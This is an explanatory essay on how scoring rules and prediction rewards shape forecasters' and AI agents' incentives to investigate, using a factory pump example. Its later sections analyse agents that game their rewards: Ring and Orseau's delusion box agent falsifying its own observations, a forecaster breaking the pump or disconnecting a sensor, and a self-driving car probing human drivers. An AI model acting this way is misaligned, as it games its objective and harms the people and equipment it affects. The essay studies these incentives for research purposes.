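index = ∫₀¹ (*x*(1 − *x*) / G″(*x*))^(ℓ/4) d*x*.

A lower index means a smaller expected error once flips are cheap enough. The number ℓ sets how heavily large errors count, with ℓ = 1 for absolute error and ℓ = 2 for squared error. For squared error, the index is 0.080 for the Brier score and 0.073 for the log score, so the mean squared error is about 9% smaller under the log score. A less familiar rule, which gives a score of −√((1 − *x*)/*x*) when the forecaster assigned probability *x* to what happened, has a slightly lower index of 0.072. It penalises confident mistakes more harshly than the log score.

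The ranking changes as ℓ rises. The less familiar rule is close to the best possible when ℓ is 1 or 2, as is the log score when ℓ is 4 and the Brier score when ℓ is 16. When ℓ is 128, the best of the common rules is the spherical score, which divides *x* by √(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). When ℓ is large, the measure depends almost entirely on the worst errors, which tend to occur with nearly fair coins, whose flips are the noisiest. The Brier score gives a forecaster more reason to flip those coins than the log score does. The index is exact only as the cost approaches zero, but in Neyman's simulations it also predicted the ranking at realistic costs.

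Chen and Yu also study repeated sampling, but their designer knows only a set of signals that the forecaster might have, and wants to maximize the reward from the least rewarding one. If the set contains every signal that moves the belief by at least a certain average squared amount, the Brier score is the best smooth rule as that amount shrinks. The least rewarding signal is one that arrives where G curves least. Because G must stay between 0 and 1, curving it more in one place means curving it less in another, so the minimum reward is highest when G curves evenly, as it does under the Brier score.

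If the signals are coin flips, the log score is best instead. A flip can move a belief of 0.5 a long way but hardly moves one of 0.98, so an evenly bent curve gives a forecaster little reason to keep flipping a coin that nearly always lands heads. The log score bends more sharply towards the ends, which keeps the incentive for each flip about the same at every belief. Neyman and Chen and Yu study the same kind of coin but can favour different rules, because Neyman looks for the rule that minimises the average error, while Chen and Yu look for the one that makes the weakest incentive as strong as possible.

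### When the belief moves away from the point

A weakness of the V-shaped pump rule is that after one weak test, a second on its own adds nothing to the expected reward. The first test moves the belief from 0.30 to either 0.39 or 0.22. The second could bring it back to 0.30 but not past it, so the forecaster would give the same answer whatever the result. Under the Brier reward, the second test would still add nearly 0.007 on average.

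A designer who could see the forecaster's belief would move the point as the belief changed. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study what a designer can do without seeing it. In one example, an analyst searches a company's accounts for a red flag before a client buys the company. Each period of work has a cost and may turn up one piece of evidence. The client sees neither the work nor the evidence, and the final reward must lie between 0 and 1. Finding nothing can also be informative, so the analyst's belief may drift as the search continues.

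The client could use a fixed scoring rule, under which the analyst reports once at the end, or a dynamic contract, under which the rewards depend on when the analyst reports. Raising the rewards over time would backfire, because the analyst could stop working and wait, or hold back an early discovery until it paid more. Lowering them can help, because it makes stopping and guessing less attractive as the analyst grows more confident.

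Li and Libgober prove that a fixed rule works as well as any dynamic contract in three kinds of search:

- Finding nothing leaves the belief unchanged. The best rule is then a V with its point at the initial belief.
- Any evidence the analyst finds settles the question. A V is still best, but its point generally has to move away from the initial belief, to balance the incentive to start against the incentive to keep going.
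- Only one kind of evidence can turn up. The best fixed rule may then have to pay something even for a wrong answer.

In some cases, every fixed rule leads to strictly less work than the best dynamic contract. This happens when the evidence is inconclusive, can point either way, and is informative enough for the effort it takes to gather, provided that the belief starts below one half and drifts only slowly, and the deadline is long enough.

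Li and Libgober also work through an example with ten periods and an initial belief of two thirds. When each period of work costs between 0.041 and 0.049, a dynamic contract can keep an analyst who finds nothing searching for all ten periods, but no fixed rule can. The dynamic contract offers a generous reward for one type of report early on and withdraws it later. Under a fixed rule, that reward would remain available to the end, so an analyst who had worked longer would choose it.

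### Forecasters who dislike risk

All of these results assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona give an example in which aversion to risk leads a forecaster to misreport. An analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success receives a Brier-type payment of up to 100. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5 to get the certain 75.

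Liu and Saona model caution with a utility of −e^(−θ*z*) for a payment of *z*, where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. They show how to adjust the payments so that honesty is optimal for any given θ. The forecaster wants to maximize average utility, so they want e^(−θ*z*) to be as small as possible on average. Honesty is optimal exactly when the values of e^(−θ*z*) come from straight lines that touch a positive, downward-bending curve from above, which is the usual construction turned upside down.

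This works only if the designer knows θ. Apart from special cases for reports of exactly 0 or 1, only two kinds of rule make honesty optimal at every level of risk aversion. One ignores the report, and the other is the guessing reward, so neither elicits an exact probability.

When every payment must lie between 0 and 1, the rule that most encourages investigation has an upside-down V as its transformed curve, again with the peak at the initial belief. Some rules that give a risk-neutral forecaster the same incentive to investigate give a risk-averse forecaster different incentives. For example, a fixed bonus paid whenever the pump runs, regardless of the report, affects only the risk-averse forecaster's incentive, because it changes how bad the worst results are.

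Applying Liu and Saona's formulas to the pump shows how much this can matter. Two V-shaped rules both make the strong test worth 0.21 to a risk-neutral forecaster. The first is the rule above, which pays 1 for "above" if the pump fails and 0.43 for "below" if it runs. The second adds 0.57 to every payment when the pump runs. Once both are adjusted so that honesty remains optimal for a forecaster with θ = 1, the strong test is worth 0.18 to that forecaster under the first rule and 0.27 under the second.

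More risk aversion doesn't always mean less investigation. In another of their examples, the initial belief is 0.5, a signal moves it to 0.75 or 0.25, and the forecaster receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The signal is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral forecaster and 0.263 to one with risk aversion θ of about 0.69. Its value falls towards zero as θ grows, because an extremely cautious forecaster cares only about the worst case, which is a reward of 0 with or without the signal.

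### Designing for less investigation

These researchers want forecasters to work harder. Their results don't directly address a designer who wants forecasters to investigate less, so the implications for that designer are inferences.

Shrinking the reward reduces investigation, but less than proportionally. In Neyman's coin model, the number of flips scales with the square root of the reward, so cutting the flips to a tenth requires cutting the reward, and with it the penalty for dishonesty, to a hundredth.

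Another option is to straighten the curve around the forecaster's current belief. A mixture of 99% guessing reward and 1% Brier reward is strictly proper, and it makes a single weak pump test worth only 0.00007 at a belief of 0.3. But it also weakens the incentive to report honestly, since reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0001. The same mixture makes a conclusive inspection worth 0.299, compared with 0.21 under the ordinary Brier reward. A designer worried about intrusive investigation could therefore be worse off with the mixture than with the Brier reward, because it increases the incentive for drastic checks even though it leaves almost no incentive for small ones.

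The Brier score gives a forecaster who is already nearly certain less reason to keep sampling than the log score does, as with the coin that lands heads 5% of the time. Asking for one report under a fixed rule can also lead to less work than a contract that adapts over time, although in Li and Libgober's three special cases both lead to the same amount.

A designer can also keep the scoring rule and limit or charge for investigation. A charge slightly above the value of the first weak pump test wouldn't be enough, because a forecaster who looks ahead would still start testing at a charge of 0.008. Only a charge of at least 0.01 would rule out testing altogether, because that is the most a weak test can add at any belief the forecaster might reach.

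## Rewards for accuracy, for learning and for surprise

Some engineers reward accurate predictions because they want an agent to investigate. Other researchers have rewarded agents for learning, whatever the subject, or for encountering something they failed to predict. All three rewards can make an agent look curious, but they draw its attention to different things.

Suppose the pump forecaster has time for one of four activities. They could run the strong test, open a sealed box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball, watch a screen flicker once to black or white at random, or look at a blank wall. In the table below, accuracy is the expected gain in log score on the pump question. Learning is the information gain about two hidden facts, the pump's fate and the colour of the ball. Surprise is the expected value of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave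 to what they then saw.

| Activity | Accuracy | Learning | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the strong pump test | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.677 |
| Open the box | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Watch one random flicker | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Look at the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for accuracy favours the pump test. A reward for learning favours opening the box first and then running the test. A reward for surprise makes the box and the screen equally attractive at first, but the screen can keep surprising the forecaster indefinitely after the box has produced its one surprise.

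### Paying a machine to guess

A surveillance system that can run only a few of its cameras at once has to choose where to look. Engineers often model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the system takes an action, the hidden state of the world may change, and an observation provides some evidence about the new state. The system keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state.

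Standard planning methods for POMDPs need a reward that depends on the state and the action. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is awkward for surveillance. A robot heading for a door does better in some states than in others, but a surveillance system only has to identify the current state. Rewarding low entropy would express that goal, but most planners can't use such a reward because entropy depends on the system's belief about the state.

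Spaan and colleagues avoided this problem with the POMDP with information rewards. At every step, the system takes an ordinary action, such as switching on a camera, and guesses the state. The guess has no effect on the world and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward depends only on the state and the action. Switching on a camera earns nothing by itself, but the right cameras lead to better guesses, so a planner that maximises the reward will choose them.

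Another method keeps entropy as the goal and approximates its curve with tangent lines. Satsangi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent, because each line corresponds to a possible guess. If there are two states and the lines touch the negative entropy curve at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, the matching reward is about −0.36 for a correct guess and −1.20 for a wrong one. These are the log scores of a forecaster who may report only 0.3 or 0.7. Each additional report allowed adds a line, and if every report is allowed, the lines reproduce the whole curve.

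Planning takes a lot of computation when the system can run several cameras at once. There are 15,504 ways to choose five cameras out of 20. Satsangi and colleagues' planner adds one camera at a time, each time picking the one that raises the expected reward most, so it checks only 90 options. They prove that, under certain conditions, this method loses only a limited amount of reward. One condition is that a camera adds less to a large set than to a small one. The encrypted maintenance log and its key would violate this condition because each is useless without the other.

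### How closely a reward for guessing tracks uncertainty

A later paper measures the difference between negative entropy and the simple reward of 1 or 0. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, consider a question with *n* possible answers. A system that always guesses a particular answer expects a reward equal to the probability of that answer, which is a straight line when plotted against that probability. Subtracting ln(e + *n* − 1) lowers the line until it just touches the negative entropy curve from below. The system can choose the best guess at each belief, so its expected reward follows the highest of these lines. Writing H for the entropy and *m* for the probability of the likeliest answer, the result is

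0 ≤ −H − [*m* − ln(e + *n* − 1)] ≤ ln(e + *n* − 1) − 1.

The gap is zero when the most likely answer has a probability of e/(e + *n* − 1) and the other answers are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, that probability is 0.73. The gap is widest when the system is certain, because −H is then 0 and *m* is 1. The subtracted constant doesn't affect behaviour, since it is the same whatever the system does.

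The bound is fairly loose. With two answers, the gap can reach 0.31, while entropy ranges from 0 to 0.69. With ten answers, the gap can reach 1.46 and entropy 2.30, and with 2,500 answers, the gap can reach 6.82 and entropy 7.82. The bound also depends on the size of the reward. Raising the reward for a correct guess from 1 to 2 tightens the bound to about 1.10 for ten answers, although doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best.

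A small gap between the curves also doesn't guarantee that every useful observation increases the expected reward. At the pump forecaster's belief of 0.3, the line lies only 0.002 below the curve, yet the weak pump test adds nothing to the expected number of correct guesses. Satsangi and colleagues propose to fix this by offering more kinds of guess. For example, the system could be allowed to abstain for a fixed reward, which would be its best choice when it was very uncertain. Each new option adds another line, and the designer can make the gap as small as they like.

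### Two networks that train each other

Calculating information gain directly requires a model of how the world changes and what each sensor would show. Satsangi and colleagues avoid the need for this model with a deep anticipatory network, which consists of two neural networks, called Q and M, that learn together.

The Q network receives the history of past actions and observations and estimates the future reward from each available action. The system takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random choices during training, and adds the resulting observation to the history. The M network then uses the history to predict the hidden answer. The researchers have the true answers for the training examples, so they can train the M network as an ordinary classifier. The Q network receives a reward of 1 if the M network's prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The M network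 gets more useful evidence as the Q network's choices improve, and as its own predictions improve, the reward becomes a more reliable signal of which choices help.

Satsangi and colleagues tested this on four hours of recordings from a shopping mall. At each step, the deep anticipatory network chose one of ten cameras and predicted which of 2,500 grid squares a person was standing in. They compared it with a system that chose cameras at random and with one rewarded for choosing a camera that could see the person. On 500 test recordings, the network tracked people more accurately than either.

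The comparison with random choice is more informative, because the system that chose randomly also had a trained M network. The system rewarded for seeing the person had no M network and only reported what its camera showed, so poorer prediction may explain some of its disadvantage. The particle filter, a conventional tracking method, earned less than half the reward of the deep anticipatory network even after extensive tuning.

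In a second experiment, the system started with a blank image and uncovered one piece at a time, trying to identify a handwritten digit or an item of clothing. With digits, it was right in more than 10 of the 12 steps on average, so one or two pieces were often enough. Clothing took a couple more pieces. Systems rewarded at every step learned faster than systems rewarded only at the end. Rewarding every step gives the system a reason to find the most informative pieces early and also trains the M network to answer from incomplete evidence.

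### Newer systems that learn where to look

Researchers have since applied the same idea to larger networks and to other senses. *Tactile MNIST* (2025) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to identify objects by touch. The robot must make a prediction at every step and loses reward for each error, so it gets more reward by quickly finding informative places to touch.

In *APPLE*, Schneider, de Farias and colleagues (2025) trained agents on several of these tasks, with prediction error as the main part of the reward. Two versions of their system identified raised digits with 87% and 89% accuracy by the end of the allotted time. A system that touched places at random but learned to interpret its touch readings reached about 74%. In another task, an agent had to find a wrench and work out which way it was pointing. It learned to sweep the platform in a circle until it touched the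 handle, then slide along it to find out which end was which. Nobody had programmed or directly rewarded either movement.

Choosing where to touch helped much less in some tasks. When the agents had to estimate a digit's volume, their final errors were 0.99 and 1.05 cubic centimetres, compared with 1.07 for random touching. In an older benchmark with only four objects, a few random touches were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. The reward for accuracy encourages an agent to choose its observations carefully only when random ones would leave it uncertain.

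Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, trained a system called AdaptiveNN to decide where to look in an image and when to stop, guided only by how well it performed its task. On seven standard benchmarks, it needed between a quarter and an eighth of the computation of comparable systems that process the whole image, without losing accuracy. On road-sign recognition, it needed 28 times less computation. When trained to detect pneumonia, it learned to look at the damaged parts of the lung, although the training labels recorded only whether the patient had the disease.

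Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, use a reward that pays for improvement instead of accuracy. Their system sees an image through a few glimpses, each sharp in the centre and blurred towards the edges, much as a human eye does. It makes a prediction after every glimpse, and the reward for choosing the next glimpse is

reward = cross-entropy before the glimpse − cross-entropy after it.

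Cross-entropy here is the negative of the log score, so the reward for each glimpse is the increase in log score it produces. If the predictions are well calibrated, the average reward for a glimpse is its information gain about the answer.

With four glimpses, the system correctly identified 68.5% of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A version that Hassler and colleagues trained and tested with random glimpses identified 63.7%. That version reached 66.3% when they gave it the glimpse locations the learned system had chosen. Better locations at test time account for just over half of the difference, and training with well-chosen glimpses accounts for the rest. The reward has no term for novelty, but the learned system still tended not to return to places it had just seen, because it usually learns less from a second look at the same place.

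Looking selectively isn't always more accurate than seeing the whole image at once. A system that saw the whole image, with as many pixels as the four glimpses combined, got 70.5% right. Hassler and colleagues suggest that some of the glimpses' pixels were redundant, because the glimpses sampled the centre at a higher resolution than the image itself had.

Rewarding improvement is almost equivalent to rewarding final accuracy. Over several glimpses, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total reward is the final log score minus the initial one. The two rewards can create different incentives if the system also controls its initial prediction, because it could then increase the total by making that prediction less accurate. FoAViS prevents this by using the reward for improvement to train only the part that chooses where to look, while a separate training objective makes the predictions as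 accurate as possible from the start.

### Surprise and the noisy television

These systems all have a fixed question to answer, but a curious agent needs a reward that works without one. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. The agent would then seek out situations it didn't understand, and the resulting data would improve the model.

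This works as long as the errors come from ignorance. But some things, such as static on a television, are random and stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch static indefinitely, collecting a reward for every new pattern and learning nothing. To avoid this, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of the errors. Such an agent has no incentive to keep watching static, because its predictions never improve, or a blank wall, because they are already perfect.

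The pump test shows how learning and surprise differ. Before the strong test, the forecaster expects a flag with probability 0.41, which makes the average surprise 0.677. Of this, 0.229 is information about the pump. The other 0.448 is noise, meaning uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the forecaster already knew whether the pump would fail. In general,

average surprise = information gain + noise.

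A reward for surprise gives equal weight to the part that is information and the part that is noise. The surprise is all information with the box and all noise with the random screen.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The AI researcher Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this distinction into precise definitions of idealised agents. These agents assign a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. As they act and observe, they rule out some environments and change the probabilities of others.

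*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two agents. The entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for surprise, so it seeks observations to which it had assigned a low probability. The information-seeking agent is rewarded for information gain, so it tries to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent because random observations remain improbable. The information-seeking agent ignores them once it has learned that they are random, because they no longer help it identify its environment.

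If the environment has no randomness, the noise term disappears and both agents have good reason to explore. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in every computable environment without randomness, both agents eventually act as well as an agent with the same goal that knew the environment from the start.

*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference between rewarding surprise and rewarding learning in a simple simulation. The agents start in a grid they can explore, next to a tile that produces random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stay to watch the tile instead of exploring, while an information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

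The information-seeking agent avoids the trap only if it can recognise randomness. If its hypotheses included only environments in which the screen flickers in a fixed pattern, each new flicker would rule out about half of the remaining patterns, and the agent would count that as learning. It would keep watching, like the entropy-seeking agents. A practical system with a poor model of noise could make the same mistake.

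The information-seeking agent is also curious about far more than a forecaster with a prediction reward is. It would open the sealed box in the factory because it didn't know what was inside. The pump forecaster would open it only if the colour of the ball were evidence about the pump, or if the box contained something that would help it learn about the pump. *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference* (Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts, 2025) gives the example of an inspection robot that brings a flashlight because it will need one later. Picking up the flashlight reveals nothing, so a robot that considered only its next observation would leave it behind. A robot that planned further ahead would take it even if it were rewarded only for reading a gas meter correctly.

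### The delusion box

A prediction reward can also produce an agent that avoids learning. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four idealised agents, each with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to pass observations through unchanged, alter them or replace them.

The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that it will program the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros. It will then score perfectly but no longer observe the outside world.

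They argue that a predictor of this kind makes more errors when it has to learn a more complicated environment. Learning that a delusion box exists takes fewer errors than learning everything else about the world, so the agent will usually discover the box while it is still making mistakes about its surroundings. Once it thinks the box probably exists, it could only lose points by continuing to watch the world.

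An agent rewarded through a signal in its observations uses the box to set the signal to its maximum. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes uses the box to show itself that it has succeeded. Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these conclusions with informal arguments and some calculations, and they don't claim to have proved them all. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

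The result also depends on the environment containing no randomness. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, as did the agents that stayed beside the random tile in *AIXIjs*. It has no incentive to make its inputs predictable, but it could still get stuck observing random noise.

The prediction-seeking agent may stay somewhat interested in the world if the world can harm it. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The agent then needs to watch for threats that might end its supply of easy predictions, but watching means receiving observations it can't fully predict. They call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may still find the box very attractive.

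### The dark room

Karl Friston's influential theory in neuroscience, that brains work to minimise surprise, has a similar problem. Critics object that an animal following this rule should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it, whereas real animals get hungry, go outside and explore.

Friston's reply is that surprise depends on what an animal expects, and evolution has given animals expectations about staying fed, warm and alive. Starving in a dark room violates them. In active inference, the version of the theory that deals with planning, an agent's goals take the form of preferred observations. The agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy, which Walraven and colleagues write as a sum of three terms. Two of the terms combine to give minus the information gain, so the formula becomes

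expected free energy = −(information gain about the hidden state) − (average logarithm of the preference for what the agent will observe).

The preferences are positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. Suppose an animal can stay in a dark room or enter a lit one, where it will see food on either the left or the right with equal probability. If it gives darkness a preference of 0.02 and each sight of food 0.49, the expected free energy is 3.91 for staying and 0.02 for leaving, so it leaves. If it prefers all three observations equally, the values are 1.10 and 0.41. It still leaves, but only because it would learn where the food is.

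The animal stays if darkness has more than half of the total preference. The reply's explanation of why an agent would leave the dark room therefore relies on the agent having suitable preferences and a separate reward for information. An agent rewarded only for predicting its observations would have neither, and would stay in the dark.

Walraven and colleagues found that preferences about observations can't directly express the goal of learning a particular fact, such as the reading on a gas meter, so they added another term to the formula. They also compared their approach with Spaan and colleagues' method, in which an agent earns its reward by correctly guessing a hidden fact.

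### Fixed questions and chosen questions

The pump forecaster and the prediction-seeking agent both earn a reward for accurate predictions, but their incentives to look differ. The forecaster will have to answer the same question about the pump whatever they do with their time, so they gain by looking. The prediction-seeking agent has to predict whatever it observes next, so it chooses its next question when it chooses what to look at, and it can gain by refusing to look.

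The usual proof that information is valuable doesn't apply to the prediction-seeking agent. The proof assumes the forecaster can ignore a test result and give the same answer as before. An agent that turns from the wall to the random screen can't ignore what the screen shows, because its score now depends on predicting it. Its expected log score falls from 0, the best possible, to −0.693.

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to investigate if it can't control the observations it must predict. Suppose it must predict tomorrow's reading on a thermometer fixed to the roof. Checking a barometer would improve its forecast. But if it could move the thermometer into a refrigerator, it could predict the reading accurately without knowing anything about the weather.

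People can face the same choice without tampering with anything. A forecaster paid for average accuracy on questions of their own choosing could score very well by predicting only that the sun will rise. To encourage investigation, whoever pays the forecaster has to choose the questions, or at least give more credit for hard ones.

The prediction-seeking agent may also look curious at first. Until it finds the delusion box, it has to learn about its surroundings, both to improve its predictions and to find somewhere predictable. Someone watching only this early period might mistake it for a knowledge-seeking agent, though the two would behave very differently once they found the box.

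A question about the outside world can also turn into a question about the agent's own inputs. If the factory relies on a sensor to detect pump failure, the forecaster is predicting what the sensor will report. A forecaster who can disconnect the sensor can control that report without changing the pump, just as an agent with a delusion box can control its own inputs.

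## Observing, experimenting and controlling the outcome

A forecaster with a fixed question can look for the answer, or can act on the world until the answer is easier to predict. The pump forecaster has options of both kinds:

| Kind of action | At the factory | What it changes besides the forecaster's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading what exists | Open the maintenance log | Almost nothing |
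| Asking people | Question the mechanic | Takes up the mechanic's time and draws attention to the pump |
| Installing a sensor | Bolt a vibration meter to the casing | Adds a device and a new set of records |
| Experimenting | Run the pump at high pressure and watch | Puts the pump under strain |
| Fixing the outcome | Replace the seal, or wreck the pump | Changes the chance of failure |

Actions further down the table intervene more in the world, but they aren't always more harmful. Reading somebody's medical file can be worse than bolting a meter to a pump. The categories also overlap. If a forecaster asks a mechanic about the seal just to get an answer, the mechanic may decide to replace it, which can change the outcome.

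The scoring rule does not account for any of this. Evidence as good as the strong pump test adds 0.089 to the Brier reward whether the forecaster finds it in a file or drills into the casing to get it.

### A stress test that can break the pump

Suppose the forecaster can run the pump at double pressure for an hour. Of 1,000 pumps like this one, the 300 that would have failed this month all break during the test, and some of the 700 sound pumps may break too. A pump that breaks during the test counts as having failed, and any pump that survives will run for the rest of the month. The forecaster sees what happened, reports 1 or 0 and earns the full reward of 1, so the test is worth 0.21, as much as a conclusive inspection.

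The number of sound pumps the test breaks doesn't affect that value, but it does change how much of the gain comes from seeing the result. The table compares the forecaster's expected reward with and without a look at the pump after the test. Without any test, the expected reward is 0.79.

| Share of sound pumps that break | Chance of failure | Reward without seeing the result | Reward after seeing it |
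| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the test breaks 10% of sound pumps, the damage makes the outcome slightly harder to predict, so a forecaster who couldn't see the result would not run it. When the test breaks 80% of them, even a forecaster who never sees the result gains by running it, because nearly every pump will then fail. Running the test without seeing the result becomes worthwhile at about 57%. At the bottom of the table, the test helps only by breaking the pump, and seeing the result adds nothing.

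The forecaster has no reason to prefer the least damaging of these tests to the one that breaks every pump, unless breaking pumps leaves it worse off.

### Four incentives in one diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which variables an agent could benefit from seeing or changing. Each variable is a node, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities that the agent tries to maximise, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

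Here is a diagram for a pump forecaster who has a vibration meter and reports in private:

seal wear → failure → score

seal wear → meter reading → report → score

meter quality → meter reading

The forecaster decides what to report, and its utility is the score it receives. It sees the meter reading, but not the wear on the seal or the quality of the meter.

*Agent Incentives* defines four incentives for diagrams with a single decision. A variable that the decision doesn't influence has value of information if seeing it before deciding would strictly raise the agent's best expected score. Seal wear and failure both have value of information. Meter quality can have it too, because knowing it helps the forecaster decide how much weight to give the reading.

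A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent knows. A policy responds to a variable if forcing that variable to some other value would change the decision in at least one possible situation. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Seal wear has a response incentive because a more worn seal changes the reading, and the reading changes the report. Failure would be very useful to know about, but it has no response incentive because it happens after the report.

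A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable is set. Writing U for the score, π for the reporting policy and *g* for a new rule that sets the variable, the condition is

max over π of E[U] < max over π and *g* of E[U when *g* sets the variable].

Every variable in the pump diagram can meet this condition, because each has a path of arrows to the score.

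An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's decision can actually influence the variable. There is one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* satisfies

E[U with X as it would be under *d* | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

On the left-hand side, only X and whatever follows from X change. The rest of the world responds to the decision the agent actually makes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything else. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

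A forecaster can have an incentive to control a variable X only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the forecaster's decision through X to its utility. The pump forecaster's private report affects only the score, so the forecaster has no incentive to control the pump. If a maintenance crew reads the report, the diagram gains the path report → maintenance → failure → score, and the forecaster may have an incentive to influence the pump through the report.

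*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains why the first and third concepts can overstate what drives an agent. A chess program would benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if the program cannot make that happen. A pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude, even if the altimeter is broken beyond repair.

Still, an incentive that the agent seems unable to act on in the diagram can matter if the diagram leaves out something the agent can do. For example, a poker player might find a way to peek at an opponent's cards. The diagrams also show only which incentives are possible, not how strong they are. A diagram with "run the stress test" as the decision would be the same whether the test broke 10% or 80% of sound pumps.

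### Changing something only to see better

An agent can also have a reason to change the world purely to get better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine-learning system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its goal. The best amount depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count.

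The system would benefit from more physical activity, because activity improves fitness. It would also benefit from updating the tracker's firmware, but only because a more accurate step count would lead to a better recommendation. Improving the distance estimate would be useless, because the estimate adds no information beyond the step count.

The diagram separates these motives, though both can apply to the same variable. Physical activity affects fitness by a path that bypasses the recommendation, so the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an incentive for direct control. The firmware affects fitness only through the recommendation, so the system has an incentive for information.

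The forecaster would gain 0.082 by replacing a factory meter as good as the weak pump test with one as good as the strong test. The pump's chance of failure would still be 0.30, but the forecaster would have altered the factory's equipment.

The things worth observing aren't always the things worth changing. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, but dirtying them some other way wouldn't make anyone fitter. Conversely, if the system already knows exactly how the firmware works, it has nothing more to learn from studying the tracker's designer, but it could still have gained if the designer had been more skilled and built a better tracker.

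The calorie system, as described, can only recommend a number, so it can't update the firmware. It has value of control over the firmware but no instrumental control incentive. It would have that incentive if it were allowed to install software.

### Experiments on human drivers

People are often the hardest part of the world to predict, and one way to learn about them is to see how they react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a simulated self-driving car that does this. The car has to work out whether a nearby human driver is attentive or distracted. Its reward at each step is

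reward = entropy before − entropy after + λ × reward for driving well.

The first two terms are the car's information gain about the driver, so a log score for predicting whether the driver is attentive would create the same incentive. λ sets the weight of ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding collisions, relative to learning.

The car looks for a short sequence of movements that would make the two types of driver behave differently, using a model of how each type would respond. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general model of human driving from recordings made in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to model distracted drivers. The car replans at every step as it sees what the driver does.

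On a simulated highway, the self-driving car edged into the human driver's lane. It also braked when the human was behind it and inched forward at an intersection. An attentive driver would react to each of these movements, while a distracted one might carry on at the same speed. Engineers would normally have to design such manoeuvres by hand, but here the planner found them.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the car with eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a phone game in others. The car identified the driver's state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. It also backed off from distracted drivers, returning to its own lane, braking less sharply or reversing to make room at the intersection.

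The researchers explicitly rewarded information gain, so the incentive was not hidden, but they did not specify the experiments that the car performed on people. These experiments are informative because an inattentive driver fails to react to something that matters, such as a car pulling in front. The car had a reason to keep those situations safe only because its reward also included a term for driving.

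The study was small, and nobody was at risk on a real road. Sadigh and colleagues did not ask whether people would accept being probed. They note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the behavior the car was meant to measure.

In later work, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that a simulated car did better overall when it probed drivers than when it learned passively, and *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies the approach to groups of people.

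### Why predictable outcomes earn more

Complete control over the pump is worth exactly as much to the forecaster as a conclusive inspection, because both lead to certainty, where G is highest.

Partial control is different from partial information. A signal leaves the average belief where it was, but control moves it, which can raise or lower the expected reward:

| Change in the chance of failure | Change in expected Brier reward |
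| --- | --- |
| From 0.3 to 0.2 | +0.05 |
| From 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.03 |
| From 0.6 to 0.5 | −0.01 |
| From 0.6 to 0.7 | +0.03 |

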